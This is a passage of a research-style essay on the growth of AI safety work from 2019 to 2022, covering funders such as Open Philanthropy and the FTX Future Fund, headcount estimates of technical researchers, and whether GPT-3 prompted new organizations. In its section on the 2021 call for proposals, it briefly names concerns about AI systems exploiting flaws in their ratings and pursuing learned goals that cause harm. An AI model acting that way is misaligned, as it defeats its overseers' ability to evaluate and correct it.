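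Funders revise their records. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14.5 million for the awards from its 2021 call. Another version of that page gives $15.7 million, and Good Ventures' page of the same title, updated in May 2025, gives $16.6 million. The lists of recipients also differ, presumably because some researchers withdrew and others joined.

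### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*). Nick Beckstead, who had recently left Open Philanthropy, ran it with four colleagues, including the philosopher William MacAskill (*Future Fund*).

Beckstead and his colleagues wanted to find out how quickly a fund could give money away responsibly. They gave more than 100 people grant budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually took no more than 72 hours to review the grants these people proposed. They also invited applications from anyone for three weeks, received more than 1,700 and funded 69.

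The FTX fund did not treat AI as much more urgent than its other causes. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, but they totaled only about $20 million, less than the fund spent on biological and other catastrophes ($30 million) or on effective altruism itself ($34 million). People whom the fund had given their own budgets made most of the AI grants. The largest AI grant was $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.

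McAleese gives two totals for the fund's AI safety grants. The first, $20 million, runs to June and matches the fund's own count. The second, $32 million, is his estimate from the fund's published list up to August. Some of the additional $12 million may have been awarded before the roughly six weeks between the two totals, because the dates on the list may show when the fund updated it rather than when it made each decision. In a copy of the list, *FTX grants*, several unrelated grants are dated 27 July, including one for a nine-week summer course on machine learning and safety that would normally have begun well before then.

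Neither total shows how much money recipients got and kept. After FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, so McAleese left out grants made after 1 August. He warned that his total could still be too high if the fund had not paid some of the earlier grants. Redwood, for example, never received its $6.6 million, which is about a fifth of the $32 million total if he included it.

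After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy funded some of FTX's grantees. Cotra started making grants in October 2022 and was soon working on these cases full-time. In November, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million, the same amount ARC had said it would give back. If the new grant replaced the old one, adding the two funders' lists together counts the money twice. About $12 million of Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2022 date from November and December. Some of this was probably a response to the collapse rather than to events in AI.

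The collapse also removed money that people had expected. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimated the loss across all of effective altruism's causes at several hundred million dollars a year.

### Whether giving rose

Spending on AI safety was growing quickly before GPT-3. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the total for 2017 at about $9 million, and 80,000 Hours put the total for 2019 at about $40 million. For 2022, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund together recorded just over $100 million. By these figures, spending more than doubled each year from 2017 to 2019, then grew by a little under 40% a year over the next three years. In dollars, it grew by about $15 million a year in the first period and about $21 million a year in the second.

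The comparison is crude because the estimates used different methods. The 2022 figure leaves out the smaller funds, but it includes the full value of multi-year grants and some FTX money that nobody received. Estimates for the years in between don't help much. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 between $10 million and $50 million, which is consistent with either a steep fall or continued growth after 2019. Still, the available totals do not show an obvious acceleration in spending after GPT-3.

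Grilo's *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* tests for a trend by fitting a straight line to Open Philanthropy's inflation-adjusted annual AI grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year and accounts for 42% of the variation among the seven totals. The p-value is 0.11, so if there were no real trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 11% of the time.

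With only seven data points, the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is $4.9 million, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. Growth fits the data better than no growth, but a conventional test can't rule out either. Grilo summarizes the result as 90% confidence that annual grants had grown. A p-value doesn't give that probability, which also depends on how likely growth seemed before anyone looked at the data.

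The CSET grant is large, but spreading it over five years would change the slope of the trend only from $9.3 million to about $9.7 million a year. Grilo also looked at the size of the 107 individual grants and found no clear trend, though a few very large grants dominate those data.

Grilo's analysis provides little evidence about GPT-3's effect on giving, even if the rise was real. A straight line shows average growth over the whole period, not whether growth sped up partway through. The data include only one complete year after GPT-3 appeared, 2021, so a single large grant could determine whether giving that year looked like a response to the model. The line also combines policy and technical work, so the rise might reflect growing interest in Washington think tanks rather than in alignment research.

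Open Philanthropy's funding for its AI fellowship, which supports doctoral students, fell after GPT-3, though a strong reaction to GPT-3 would predict a rise. Open Philanthropy lists $2.3 million for the 2020 class and $1 million for the 2021 class. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1.3 million for the 2021 class and dates it to April, so this was the first class Open Philanthropy chose after GPT-3. The 2022 class received $1.84 million, still less than in 2019 or 2020. The classes were small, with 11 researchers in 2022, so a few more or fewer good applicants could change the total considerably. But doctoral fellowships would have been an easy way to expand the field quickly if the funder had wanted to.

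Cotra gives the most direct evidence that technical funding rose. She reported about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023, and wrote that these figures were considerably larger than the annual totals for the several years before. She had access to the grants and knew their purposes, so her judgment deserves more weight than a count based on grant titles. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* also suggests that 2022 was a high point. By its broader definition, the total fell from $62 million that year to $43 million in 2023.

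### Fewer staff gave away more money

Open Philanthropy's technical grants grew just after most of the people responsible for them left. Daniel Dewey ran the program at first. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead led a team of three with Dewey and Catherine Olsson, and Asya Bergal worked with them half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left during 2021. In May 2021, Dewey received the first of two Open Philanthropy grants for his own alignment projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022*.

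For a while, nobody was clearly in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety. Holden Karnofsky handled the larger ones, including Redwood's, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, including the fellowship and the 2021 call for proposals. Cotra ran a more normal program from about the end of January 2023. Until October of that year, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical AI safety.

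A funder can spend more with fewer staff by making larger grants, since deciding whether to give $10 million to one organization may take less time than choosing 50 students to fund. But its total spending then depends heavily on whether suitable large organizations exist. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that its annual spending on AI governance "fluctuates greatly" with staff time and the opportunities it found, and its spending on technical work seems to have varied for the same reasons.

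The staff shortage also meant that some good applicants probably went unfunded. Cotra had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety, and she thought a larger team could easily double the amount it gave. Interest in the field had also grown a lot by then, so possible grantees were appearing faster than she could assess them.

New organizations may have increased Open Philanthropy's spending by giving it more groups to fund. Cotra wrote that most of her grants had gone to groups that did not exist before 2021, or to projects that had become feasible only in the previous couple of years. If GPT-3 helped any of those groups start or made their projects possible, it could have raised safety budgets without changing any donor's view of AI. However, Cotra was writing almost a year after ChatGPT's release, and the projects she meant may have needed newer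 models than GPT-3.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune from the technology companies Facebook and Asana. McAleese put it at more than $12 billion. Technology shares rose strongly in 2020 and 2021 and fell in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's AI total was the largest of the four years. The $72 million was about 0.6% of a $12 billion fortune and a modest share of the funder's overall giving. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) reported more than $400 million in grants across all causes for 2021. The value of Moskovitz's shares affected how ambitious Open Philanthropy could be in the long run, but in these years staff time limited its technical AI grants more.

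Jaan Tallinn's giving depended more directly on the market. He promised that in each year from 2020 to 2024 his grants to all causes would total at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This set his minimum at about $2 million in 2020, $14 million in 2021 and $20 million in 2022. The roughly tenfold rise came from the price of ether and required no change in his opinion of AI.

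The largest single gifts also came from cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in 2021, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it another $4 million. Together these gifts were worth more than three times what MIRI had spent in 2019. They seem unlikely to have been a response to GPT-3, because MIRI had mostly worked on mathematical theory rather than experiments with language models.

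The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other threats such as nuclear weapons, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. That is about twice the $336 million that McAleese counts as Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending up to 2024. He left the gift out of his chart of annual funding. Including it would make 2021 look like an extraordinary year for AI safety, although most of the money did not reach researchers at the time. One reader of his survey doubted that the institute would spend even $30 million in 2024.

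FTX's money had the same origin. Cryptocurrency prices reached record levels in 2021, and FTX earned its revenue from people who traded in them. The market then fell through much of 2022. These donors would have had far more to give in 2021 than in 2019 even if GPT-3 had never existed, so the growth in support for safety research from 2020 to 2022 was not necessarily a response to progress in language models.

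### The 2021 call for proposals

The kind of research Open Philanthropy funded shows its response to language models more clearly than its totals do. On 28 October 2021, it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) gives this date and shows that Cotra, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans helped write parts of the call.

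Beckstead and Bergal wrote that they were concentrating on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Beckstead and Bergal thought that training such networks on human feedback could go wrong in several ways. People may be unable to judge difficult work correctly, or a system may learn a goal that fits the training examples and then pursue it competently in new situations where it causes harm. They asked for research in four areas:

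- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in their ratings or suddenly gain unexpected abilities.
- Improving human feedback on tasks that are too difficult, slow or expensive for people to judge directly.
- Interpretability, especially methods that might work on larger networks.
- Truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids false statements, while an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A mistaken system can therefore be honest without being truthful.

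Applicants could request up to $1 million for up to two years, and they did not need a university post. Beckstead and Bergal suggested that people working on feedback or truthfulness might want to use existing language models, such as GPT-2 and EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They also offered to pay for fine-tuning OpenAI's larger models through its API. In 2019, a funder could not have offered researchers access to anything like GPT-3.

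The first published list of awards has 24 recipients, who received about $600,000 on average. Fourteen worked on feedback or on truthful and honest AI, the two areas for which Beckstead and Bergal had recommended language models. Another six worked on interpretability. Only two worked on measuring and forecasting risks, so the call did less to encourage research on whether larger models would become dangerous.

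At least 19 of the recipients were at universities, and many already specialized in language, including Samuel Bowman at New York University and Dan Klein at Berkeley. Some would have studied language models anyway, and the grants may mainly have encouraged them to work on questions relevant to alignment. The grants were still a useful way to expand the field, because established academics could bring students and expertise that the new nonprofits lacked. Open Philanthropy made four more grants in 2022 whose titles mention language models, worth about $1.2 million in total.

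GPT-3 was probably one reason for the call. Cotra had used it as an example in March 2021 when proposing research on models that already knew more than their trainers, and she later worked on the call's section about human feedback. But she had commented on a draft of the scaling laws paper before GPT-3 became public. Without GPT-3, Open Philanthropy might have reached the same view of large networks a little later by following the research that led to it.

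Open Philanthropy made the call's awards in April 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper and too late to help found the first new organizations. Anthropic, Redwood and ARC had all been running for months by then. The program was small by later standards. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months on another call for technical safety research, which covered 21 areas instead of four.

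## How many people worked full-time on technical AI safety

Probably 40 to 100 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2019, and 150 to 350 in 2022. Nobody kept a census, so these ranges come from a few rough counts that used different definitions. The field clearly grew, perhaps three- or fourfold, but the counts are too poor to show whether growth sped up after GPT-3.

### The published estimates

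Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, collected several lists of people in the field in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew that 37 of them worked on safety full-time. This list misses people who did not post, including some at MIRI, which kept most of its results private. A review of the research published in 2019 included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. That count is probably too high, since one relevant paper could be enough for a person to be included. Leech also quoted a 2017 estimate from 80,000 Hours of fewer than 100 people.

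*State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich 2021) used original research to estimate that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment at seven leading companies and university groups. In their summary, Hogarth and Benaich put the number at fewer than 50 at "the major AI labs", which presumably leaves out the universities. They excluded work on nearer-term safety problems and described Redwood and ARC separately as new, smaller groups.

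At least five people or organizations published estimates in 2022. *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, a post from June, put the number at 100 to 200. The first draft had put it at "under 1,000", and readers objected that this was far too high. 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about 300 people worked on the worst risks from AI and that two thirds of them did technical research. In September, Stephen McAleese, whose survey of funding appears in the previous section, published a count by organization.

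| Date | Source | Estimate | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Leech | 37 | Full-time researchers among Alignment Forum authors | Personal knowledge of the authors |
| 2020 | Vox, as cited by McAleese | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Unknown |
| October 2021 | Hogarth and Benaich | Under 100 | Long-term alignment researchers at seven organizations | Their own research |
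| June 2022 | *Even more early-career EAs* | 100–200 | Full-time technical researchers | Informed guess |
| 2022 | Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours | About 100 | Researchers at AI safety groups | Ten groups of about ten people |
| 2022 | A LessWrong post cited by McAleese | About 150 | Full-time technical researchers | None given |
| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | About 200 | People working directly on extreme risks, technical share only | AI Watch, a database of people and organizations |
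| September 2022 | McAleese | 277 | Full-time equivalents in technical research | Adding up organizations |
| December 2022 | 80,000 Hours, revised | About 300 | Full-time equivalents, technical share only | Average of three estimates |

Much of the table's apparent growth, about eightfold in two and a half years, comes from wider definitions and more thorough searching. Todd, for example, said his estimate of 100 was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. He later used 300 in an introduction to effective altruism, although he thought that was more likely to be too high than too low.

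80,000 Hours was explicit about this when it raised its total from 300 to 400. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023), the higher number was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. It combined three estimates of technical staff:

- 196 FTE, from the organizations in AI Watch.
- 580 FTE, from a method of Leech's that includes a share of ordinary academic computer science.
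- 267 FTE, from McAleese's count with minor changes.

Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 312. Without the academic method, which counts some university researchers who do not think of themselves as working on AI safety, the mean falls to about 229. The 90% range for the academic method alone was 125 to 1,848.

The revised estimate also does not independently support McAleese's, because his count is one of its three inputs. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also cited a recent estimate of 300 technical researchers and called it plausible "if we're counting generously".

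State of AI Report's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimated that large AI labs alone had 300 safety researchers, up from under 100 the year before. This does not fit the other estimates. McAleese counted only 55 at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together. The large labs are unlikely to have tripled their alignment staff in a year without anyone else noticing, so the 2022 report probably used a broader definition of safety.

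### McAleese's 2022 count

McAleese listed every organization he could find and estimated how many people at each did technical safety research full-time. He relied mainly on staff pages, on asking people who worked there, and on the names on posts and papers. He included engineers and theoretical researchers but not people who worked on policy, whom he estimated separately at 86. The table shows his figures after he corrected them in response to readers.

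| Group | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 10 | 5–30 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 |
| Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | 10 | 5–15 |
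| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 |
| Groups led by Samuel Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger | 23 | 9–30 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2 | 2–5 |
| Six smaller groups | 20 | 13–39 |
| **Total** | **277** | **99–558** |

McAleese got the range for the total by adding up all the low ends and all the high ends. The total would be as low as 99 only if he had overestimated nearly every group by as much as he thought possible. If the errors for different groups are unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of about 200 to 375. But some errors are shared, because a stricter definition of safety research would lower most of the estimates at once, so the right range is wider than this but narrower than McAleese's.

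The largest row, "Other", makes up 29% of the total and consists of Alignment Forum authors whom McAleese could not place at any listed organization. Some were established independent researchers, but others were graduate students or participants in training programs such as SERI MATS. 80,000 Hours excluded people who were still learning the necessary skills, so it would have left out some of the people in this row.

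This row also shows how hard it is to remove double counting. McAleese first entered the Alignment Forum as a group of 50 people. A reader pointed out that about half of its top authors that year were already counted under their employers, such as ARC, MIRI and DeepMind. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and removed those who appeared elsewhere in the table, which raised his estimate to 80.

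Readers questioned several other rows. CHAI's website listed 40 people, but 21 were graduate students and 11 were interns. One reader thought only about six people there did recognizable alignment research. McAleese lowered his estimate for CHAI from 30 to 25. The same reader would have counted about four people at FHI instead of ten. McAleese also lowered his estimate for MIRI from 15 to 10 after finding nine research staff and one leader on its website.

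A separate survey from the same year, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, supports the DeepMind figure, with 20 to 25 people on two alignment teams. It lists only four people at FAR, compared with McAleese's ten. For OpenAI, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave about seven people on the team working on how to supervise very capable systems. Christiano's team had also had seven people in October 2020. McAleese's count of 20 may include people elsewhere in the company whose work was relevant to safety, and the count depends heavily on how safety work is defined.

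McAleese trusted the estimate for Anthropic least, because many of the company's staff worked on training large models as well as on safety. Hogarth and Benaich estimated in October 2021 that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on long-term alignment. Applied to the roughly 40 employees it had the following spring, that share gives about 17 people, close to McAleese's 15. Counting all 40 would raise the world total only from 277 to 302, so how Anthropic's engineers are classified matters much less for estimating the size of the field in 2022 than for judging the company.

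### How many people worked at the new groups

Anthropic, Redwood and ARC had 29 of the 277 people, or about 10%. ARC's figure of two looks low because Beth Barnes's evaluation team had started there that year, but a few more people would barely change the percentage.

McAleese also made a table of founding years, with 18 entries and 237 people. Half of its entries date from 2021 or 2022:

| Founded | Groups | People |
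|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic, Redwood, ARC | 29 |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety, FAR, Conjecture, Aligned AI, Apart Research, Encultured AI | 40 |
| 2020 or earlier | Nine other entries | 168 |

The newer groups had 69 people, or 29% of this table's total. But the table leaves out several organizations and uses some estimates that McAleese later corrected. Those 69 people are 25% of the corrected total of 277. So the new groups changed the list of organizations much more than where researchers worked.

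Some of these people had also moved from older groups such as OpenAI and MIRI. A move between safety teams adds to the field's headcount only if the old employer hires a replacement. Even if GPT-3 had been the only reason all nine groups were founded, it would have added fewer than 69 people through them, though it might also have brought people into universities or older organizations.

### Why the yearly curves cannot show a turning point

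McAleese drew graphs of the field's growth in 2022 and again in 2025. In the 2025 graph, the number of researchers rises slowly until about 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, and then rapidly. This is weaker evidence for an effect of GPT-3 than it looks, because he did not have headcounts for past years. He estimated them from each group's founding date and present size, using a different assumption for each graph.

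In 2022, he assumed that each group had grown in a straight line from zero:

people in year t = present size × (t − founding year) / (present year − founding year)

In 2025, he assumed that each group had always been its present size. This matters for Anthropic, which his data list with 40 people and a founding date of 2021, so he counts all 40 from 2021 onward.

| Year | Anthropic, growing in a straight line | Anthropic, always its present size |
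|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 40 |
| 2022 | 10 | 40 |
| 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| 2025 | 40 | 40 |

The second assumption overcounts safety researchers in an organization's early years. It implies that Anthropic had 40 in 2021, about as many people as the whole company employed in the spring of 2022, and that DeepMind had 30 in 2010, the year it was founded.

The assumption also changes the shape of the curve for the whole field. The next table applies both assumptions to McAleese's 2022 table of founding years, counting groups founded in 2022 at full size that year.

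| Year | Each group growing in a straight line | Each group always its present size |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80 | 160 |
| 2020 | 107 | 168 |
| 2021 | 137 | 197 |
| 2022 | 237 | 237 |

From 2019 to 2020, the field grows by about a third under the first assumption and by 5% under the second. Both calculations use the same 18 entries, which don't show whether older organizations suddenly began hiring in a particular year.

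The 2025 graph turns upwards because so many groups in the newer data were founded after 2020. Adding up the groups' present sizes by founding year gives a cumulative total of about 134 people in 2019, 154 in 2020, 264 in 2021 and 406 in 2022. Of the 110 people added in 2021, 40 are at Anthropic, 20 at SERI MATS and 18 at Constellation, Redwood's shared office. Some of those 18 may be counted twice, because other safety organizations worked there. The 2022 total also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, a mistake McAleese acknowledged after a reader noticed it. Without the larger entry, the total would be 366, still about 90 more than he had counted at the time, partly because he had since discovered more organizations.

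People who changed jobs make the problem worse because they are counted twice. The data show 15 safety researchers at OpenAI in every year from 2016, despite the departures of 2020 and 2021, and also include the people who left as new researchers at Anthropic or ARC.

The totals for the years before GPT-3 may be too low because the data would leave out any team that closed before 2022. The 2022 data include only groups that still existed, and the 2025 data include only three that had ended their technical work, all in 2024, so a team that worked from 2016 to 2019 and then broke up would be missing from both. Counting such teams would make the later growth look smaller.

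McAleese also fitted exponential curves to his yearly totals, with the number of researchers growing 28% a year in the 2022 version and 21% in the 2025 version. An exponential curve has the same percentage growth every year, so it can't show whether that rate rose. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 said that about 50 people was too many for that year and guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and blamed the assumption of constant size. Another reader noticed that his figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the first version to over 100 in the second.

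### Records that do not depend on founding dates

AI Watch, a database developed by Issa Rice, records when people started jobs at organizations connected with AI safety. It lists 872 positions that began in 2019, 876 in 2020 and 931 in 2021. From these figures, hiring appears to have barely changed after GPT-3.

These figures are a poor measure of technical safety research, though. AI Watch is meant to include anyone at a relevant organization, and it lists 363 people at OpenAI alone, many of whom had nothing to do with safety. By June 2024, volunteers and paid contributors had classified only 49 of its 9,061 positions as technical research, and the subject of almost all the others was unknown. Its total falls to 717 in 2022, although every other source suggests that the field was growing, so recent positions are probably missing. In September 2022, one reader of McAleese's count found no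 entries for ARC, Conjecture or Apart Research, though ARC was in the database by 2024.

Publications are another possible measure. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected papers, forum posts, books, newsletters and interviews, and found rapid growth in alignment research from 2012 to 2022. McAleese summarized its results as growth from fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022. This twentyfold increase in five years is far larger than any plausible increase in full-time researchers.

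Most of the increase came from the Alignment Forum, which McAleese dates to 2018. Before then, researchers might have shared half-finished ideas by email or on personal blogs, where the count would have missed them. Forum posts also take less time to write than papers. The growth in publications is therefore better evidence of more open discussion of alignment than of a 20-fold increase in the number of people working on it.

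### The most defensible ranges

For 2019, the 37 full-time researchers Leech knew of are close to a minimum. If Leech's list missed all ten of the researchers McAleese later counted at MIRI, the total would be 47, close to the 50 in the Vox article. The upper end of about 100 allows for people at companies and universities who rarely posted on the forum. A much higher figure would be hard to reconcile with Hogarth and Benaich, who found fewer than 100 at seven leading organizations two years later. The totals of 134 and 160 for 2019 are almost certainly too high because they assume that groups never grew.

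For 2022, the lower end comes from applying the strictest corrections to McAleese's count, which reduce the total from 277 to 168: his minimum of 15 for "other", six people at CHAI, four at FHI, seven at OpenAI and four at FAR. A slightly stricter definition would bring it to about 150. At the upper end, the revised 80,000 Hours estimate implies a little over 300 technical researchers, and Leech guessed 350 FTE in a discussion that year. He guessed 600 when he counted everyone seriously working on at least one alignment project, regardless of hours.

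| | 2019 | 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter definition | 40 | 150 | 3.8 times |
| Broader definition | 100 | 350 | 3.5 times |

These comparisons assume that the low figures for both years use roughly the same definition, and that the high figures do too. If they don't, the number of people could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to almost 9. A reasonable guess is that it grew by a factor of three or four, or about 50% a year.

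Judging whether GPT-3 sped up this growth also requires a good estimate for about 2016. The closest is Todd's recollection of about 30 people in 2017, from the same thread as his hurried estimate of 100 for 2022. Starting from 30 people in 2017, the field would have grown about 40% a year before GPT-3 if it had 60 people in 2019, but only about 15% a year if it had 40.

In 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. He found 68 active technical organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and checked their websites himself. Some of the increase since 2022 comes from this wider search. Readers thought he had still missed many people, particularly in China and in university groups that did not describe their work as AI safety. Anthropic, Redwood and ARC had 54 of the 620 people in his data, or about 9%, almost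 the same share as in 2022. Adding the 31 at METR, which started as part of ARC, brings their share to 14%.

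## GPT-3 compared with other causes of the new organizations

GPT-3 is one of at least six possible causes of the AI safety organizations founded between 2020 and 2022. If one cause was mainly responsible, the groups' founding dates, founders and research topics should reflect it. GPT-3 influenced the research of many groups and probably the budgets of some, but EleutherAI and Conjecture are the only two for which there is good evidence that it caused their founding.

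### The rival causes

| Possible cause | What we would expect if it was the main one |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 and scaling | Founders change their minds after May 2020, plan to study large language models, and give this as a reason |
| Disputes inside OpenAI | Founders come from OpenAI and complain about its leaders; other groups appear no faster than before |
| More money | New groups appear in every cause the same donors support, soon after the donors become richer |
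| MIRI's change of strategy | A few groups start in 2021, with former MIRI staff among their founders |
| More people trained through effective altruism | Groups appear gradually and in several causes, and the growth begins before 2020 |
| Other AI results, such as GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 | Founders date their change of mind to 2019 or to the very end of 2020 |

AlphaFold 2 is the weakest candidate. Its success in a scientific competition became public on 30 November 2020, when Amodei's group was already planning to leave OpenAI. Because DeepMind built it only to predict the shapes of proteins, it also provided less evidence than GPT-3 about whether a general system would keep improving with size. None of the founders' accounts described so far mentions it. GPT-2 is a much stronger candidate, because Amodei has named it as the model that convinced him.

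These causes can work together, because donors can fund a new group only if a researcher wants to start one, and that researcher needs colleagues as well as money.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017, MIRI started a research program that it kept mostly private. Its leaders hoped to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to its parameters. Networks trained this way are hard to understand, and MIRI wanted AI whose reasoning people could follow.

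In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

MIRI wrote in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was "scaling back" the program, so it would be too strong to say that it shut the program down. Some staff left for other jobs, while others tried to rescue the research or turned to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, compared with a little over $7.4 million in 2020, so it was not planning to become much smaller. It also had enough money to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

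Buck Shlegeris is the clearest link between this decision and a new organization. He told Greenblatt on their podcast that he had worked on the research MIRI was giving up, and he was working at Redwood by mid-2021, according to his Redwood Research staff profile, *Buck Shlegeris*. MIRI did not say how many people left. The number was probably small, since MIRI had only about ten researchers in 2022, but Redwood started with only six or seven people.

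MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and similar organizations, and it often referred applicants to Redwood when they did not fit MIRI's own unusual research, according to MIRI (2024). In 2020, MIRI's Evan Hubinger began mentoring two newcomers, Mark Xu and Adam Shimi. Xu later co-wrote ARC's first major report, and Shimi ran an incubator for researchers at Conjecture. The mentoring began before MIRI announced its change of strategy, so these two cases are better evidence for the supply of trained people than for the effect of that change.

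GPT-3 may have contributed to MIRI's decision. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. If GPT-3 shortened their timelines, it would have made their slow progress more of a concern. But the December 2020 update does not mention the model, and MIRI had already said in December 2019 that it was disappointed with the program's concrete results.

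MIRI's leaders also reacted differently from people whom GPT-3 had persuaded to work on language models. They remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and expected their next projects to differ from the work that was popular elsewhere. When MIRI explained a later change of strategy in 2024, it did name GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. This makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-3 was an important but unmentioned reason in 2020.

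### Whether plans existed before GPT-3

I know of no evidence that any of the new organizations had a definite plan before May 2020, though some founders already had the beliefs or complaints that later led them to act.

Amodei is the best-documented case. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had held the same view of scaling since 2017. He set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote when GPT-1 had just come out in June 2018, apparently about two years before GPT-3. The document was not specifically about language models. Researchers were also getting results by scaling up systems that learned to play games, and he thought the same principle applied.

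At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a later date for his colleagues, saying that he and the group who became his co-founders were among the first to recognize the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. That period includes GPT-2, the scaling laws paper and GPT-3, so his statement doesn't show which of them convinced his colleagues. Amodei's objections to OpenAI's leaders, like his belief in scaling, go back to 2017, before GPT-3, but he does not seem to have begun organizing a new company until late 2020, after GPT-3 came out.

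Christiano had expected to return to theory at some point, but nothing suggests that he was planning ARC before GPT-3. Redwood's founders were working on something else until mid-2021. Leahy tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019, but he worked alone, and EleutherAI began with GPT-3.

We would expect this timing if GPT-3 had prompted people to act on beliefs they already held. It is equally consistent with a role for OpenAI's commercial turn in June 2020 or, for Redwood, MIRI's change of strategy. The timing is stronger evidence against the FTX Future Fund as a cause, because the fund opened in February 2022, after Anthropic, Redwood, ARC, FAR and Conjecture had all started. Those five employed 49 of the 69 people (about 71%) in the 2022 headcount who worked at groups founded in 2021 and 2022. The fund may have helped them grow, but it can't have prompted their founding, although donors who had become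 richer before it opened could have.

The supply of trained people was growing before GPT-3. MIRI (2019) reported that it ran eight workshops in 2019 to introduce people, particularly programmers, to AI safety, that it planned ten more for 2020, and that the workshops had led to a good number of hires at MIRI and other safety organizations. The pandemic probably disrupted the 2020 workshops.

MIRI asked people with questions about the workshops to email Shlegeris. Two years later, when he and his colleagues answered questions about Redwood, he said his years of outreach for MIRI had helped because he knew many people he could recruit or ask for advice. Redwood's founders therefore benefited from a network that was mostly built before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of GPT-3.

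Many more people wanted to enter the field than Redwood could train. About 500 applied for its December 2021 machine learning course, which it had originally planned for 20. GPT-3 may have attracted some of them, but I've found no survey of why they applied.

### New groups in biosecurity and other causes

If AI safety grew because of money and trained people, new groups should also have appeared in other causes that effective altruists support. Biosecurity, which includes work to prevent engineered pandemics, is the closest comparison. In 2019, donors in and around effective altruism gave about $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to AI safety.

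At least five groups with ties to effective altruism began work on biosecurity between 2020 and 2022:

- 1Day Sooner started in 2020 to represent people willing to be deliberately infected in vaccine trials.
- Guarding Against Pandemics, which Sam Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran, lobbied the US government to spend more on preparing for pandemics.
- The Nucleic Acid Observatory, proposed in 2021, looks for new viruses by reading the genetic material in wastewater.
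- Alvea was a company that tried to develop a COVID-19 vaccine unusually quickly.
- SecureBio works on preventing and detecting engineered pandemics.

This list covers only well-known groups, so the true number is probably higher. Most of the established institutions in the field were much older, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which dates from 1998. The years after 2019 therefore look like a period of rapid growth in biosecurity too.

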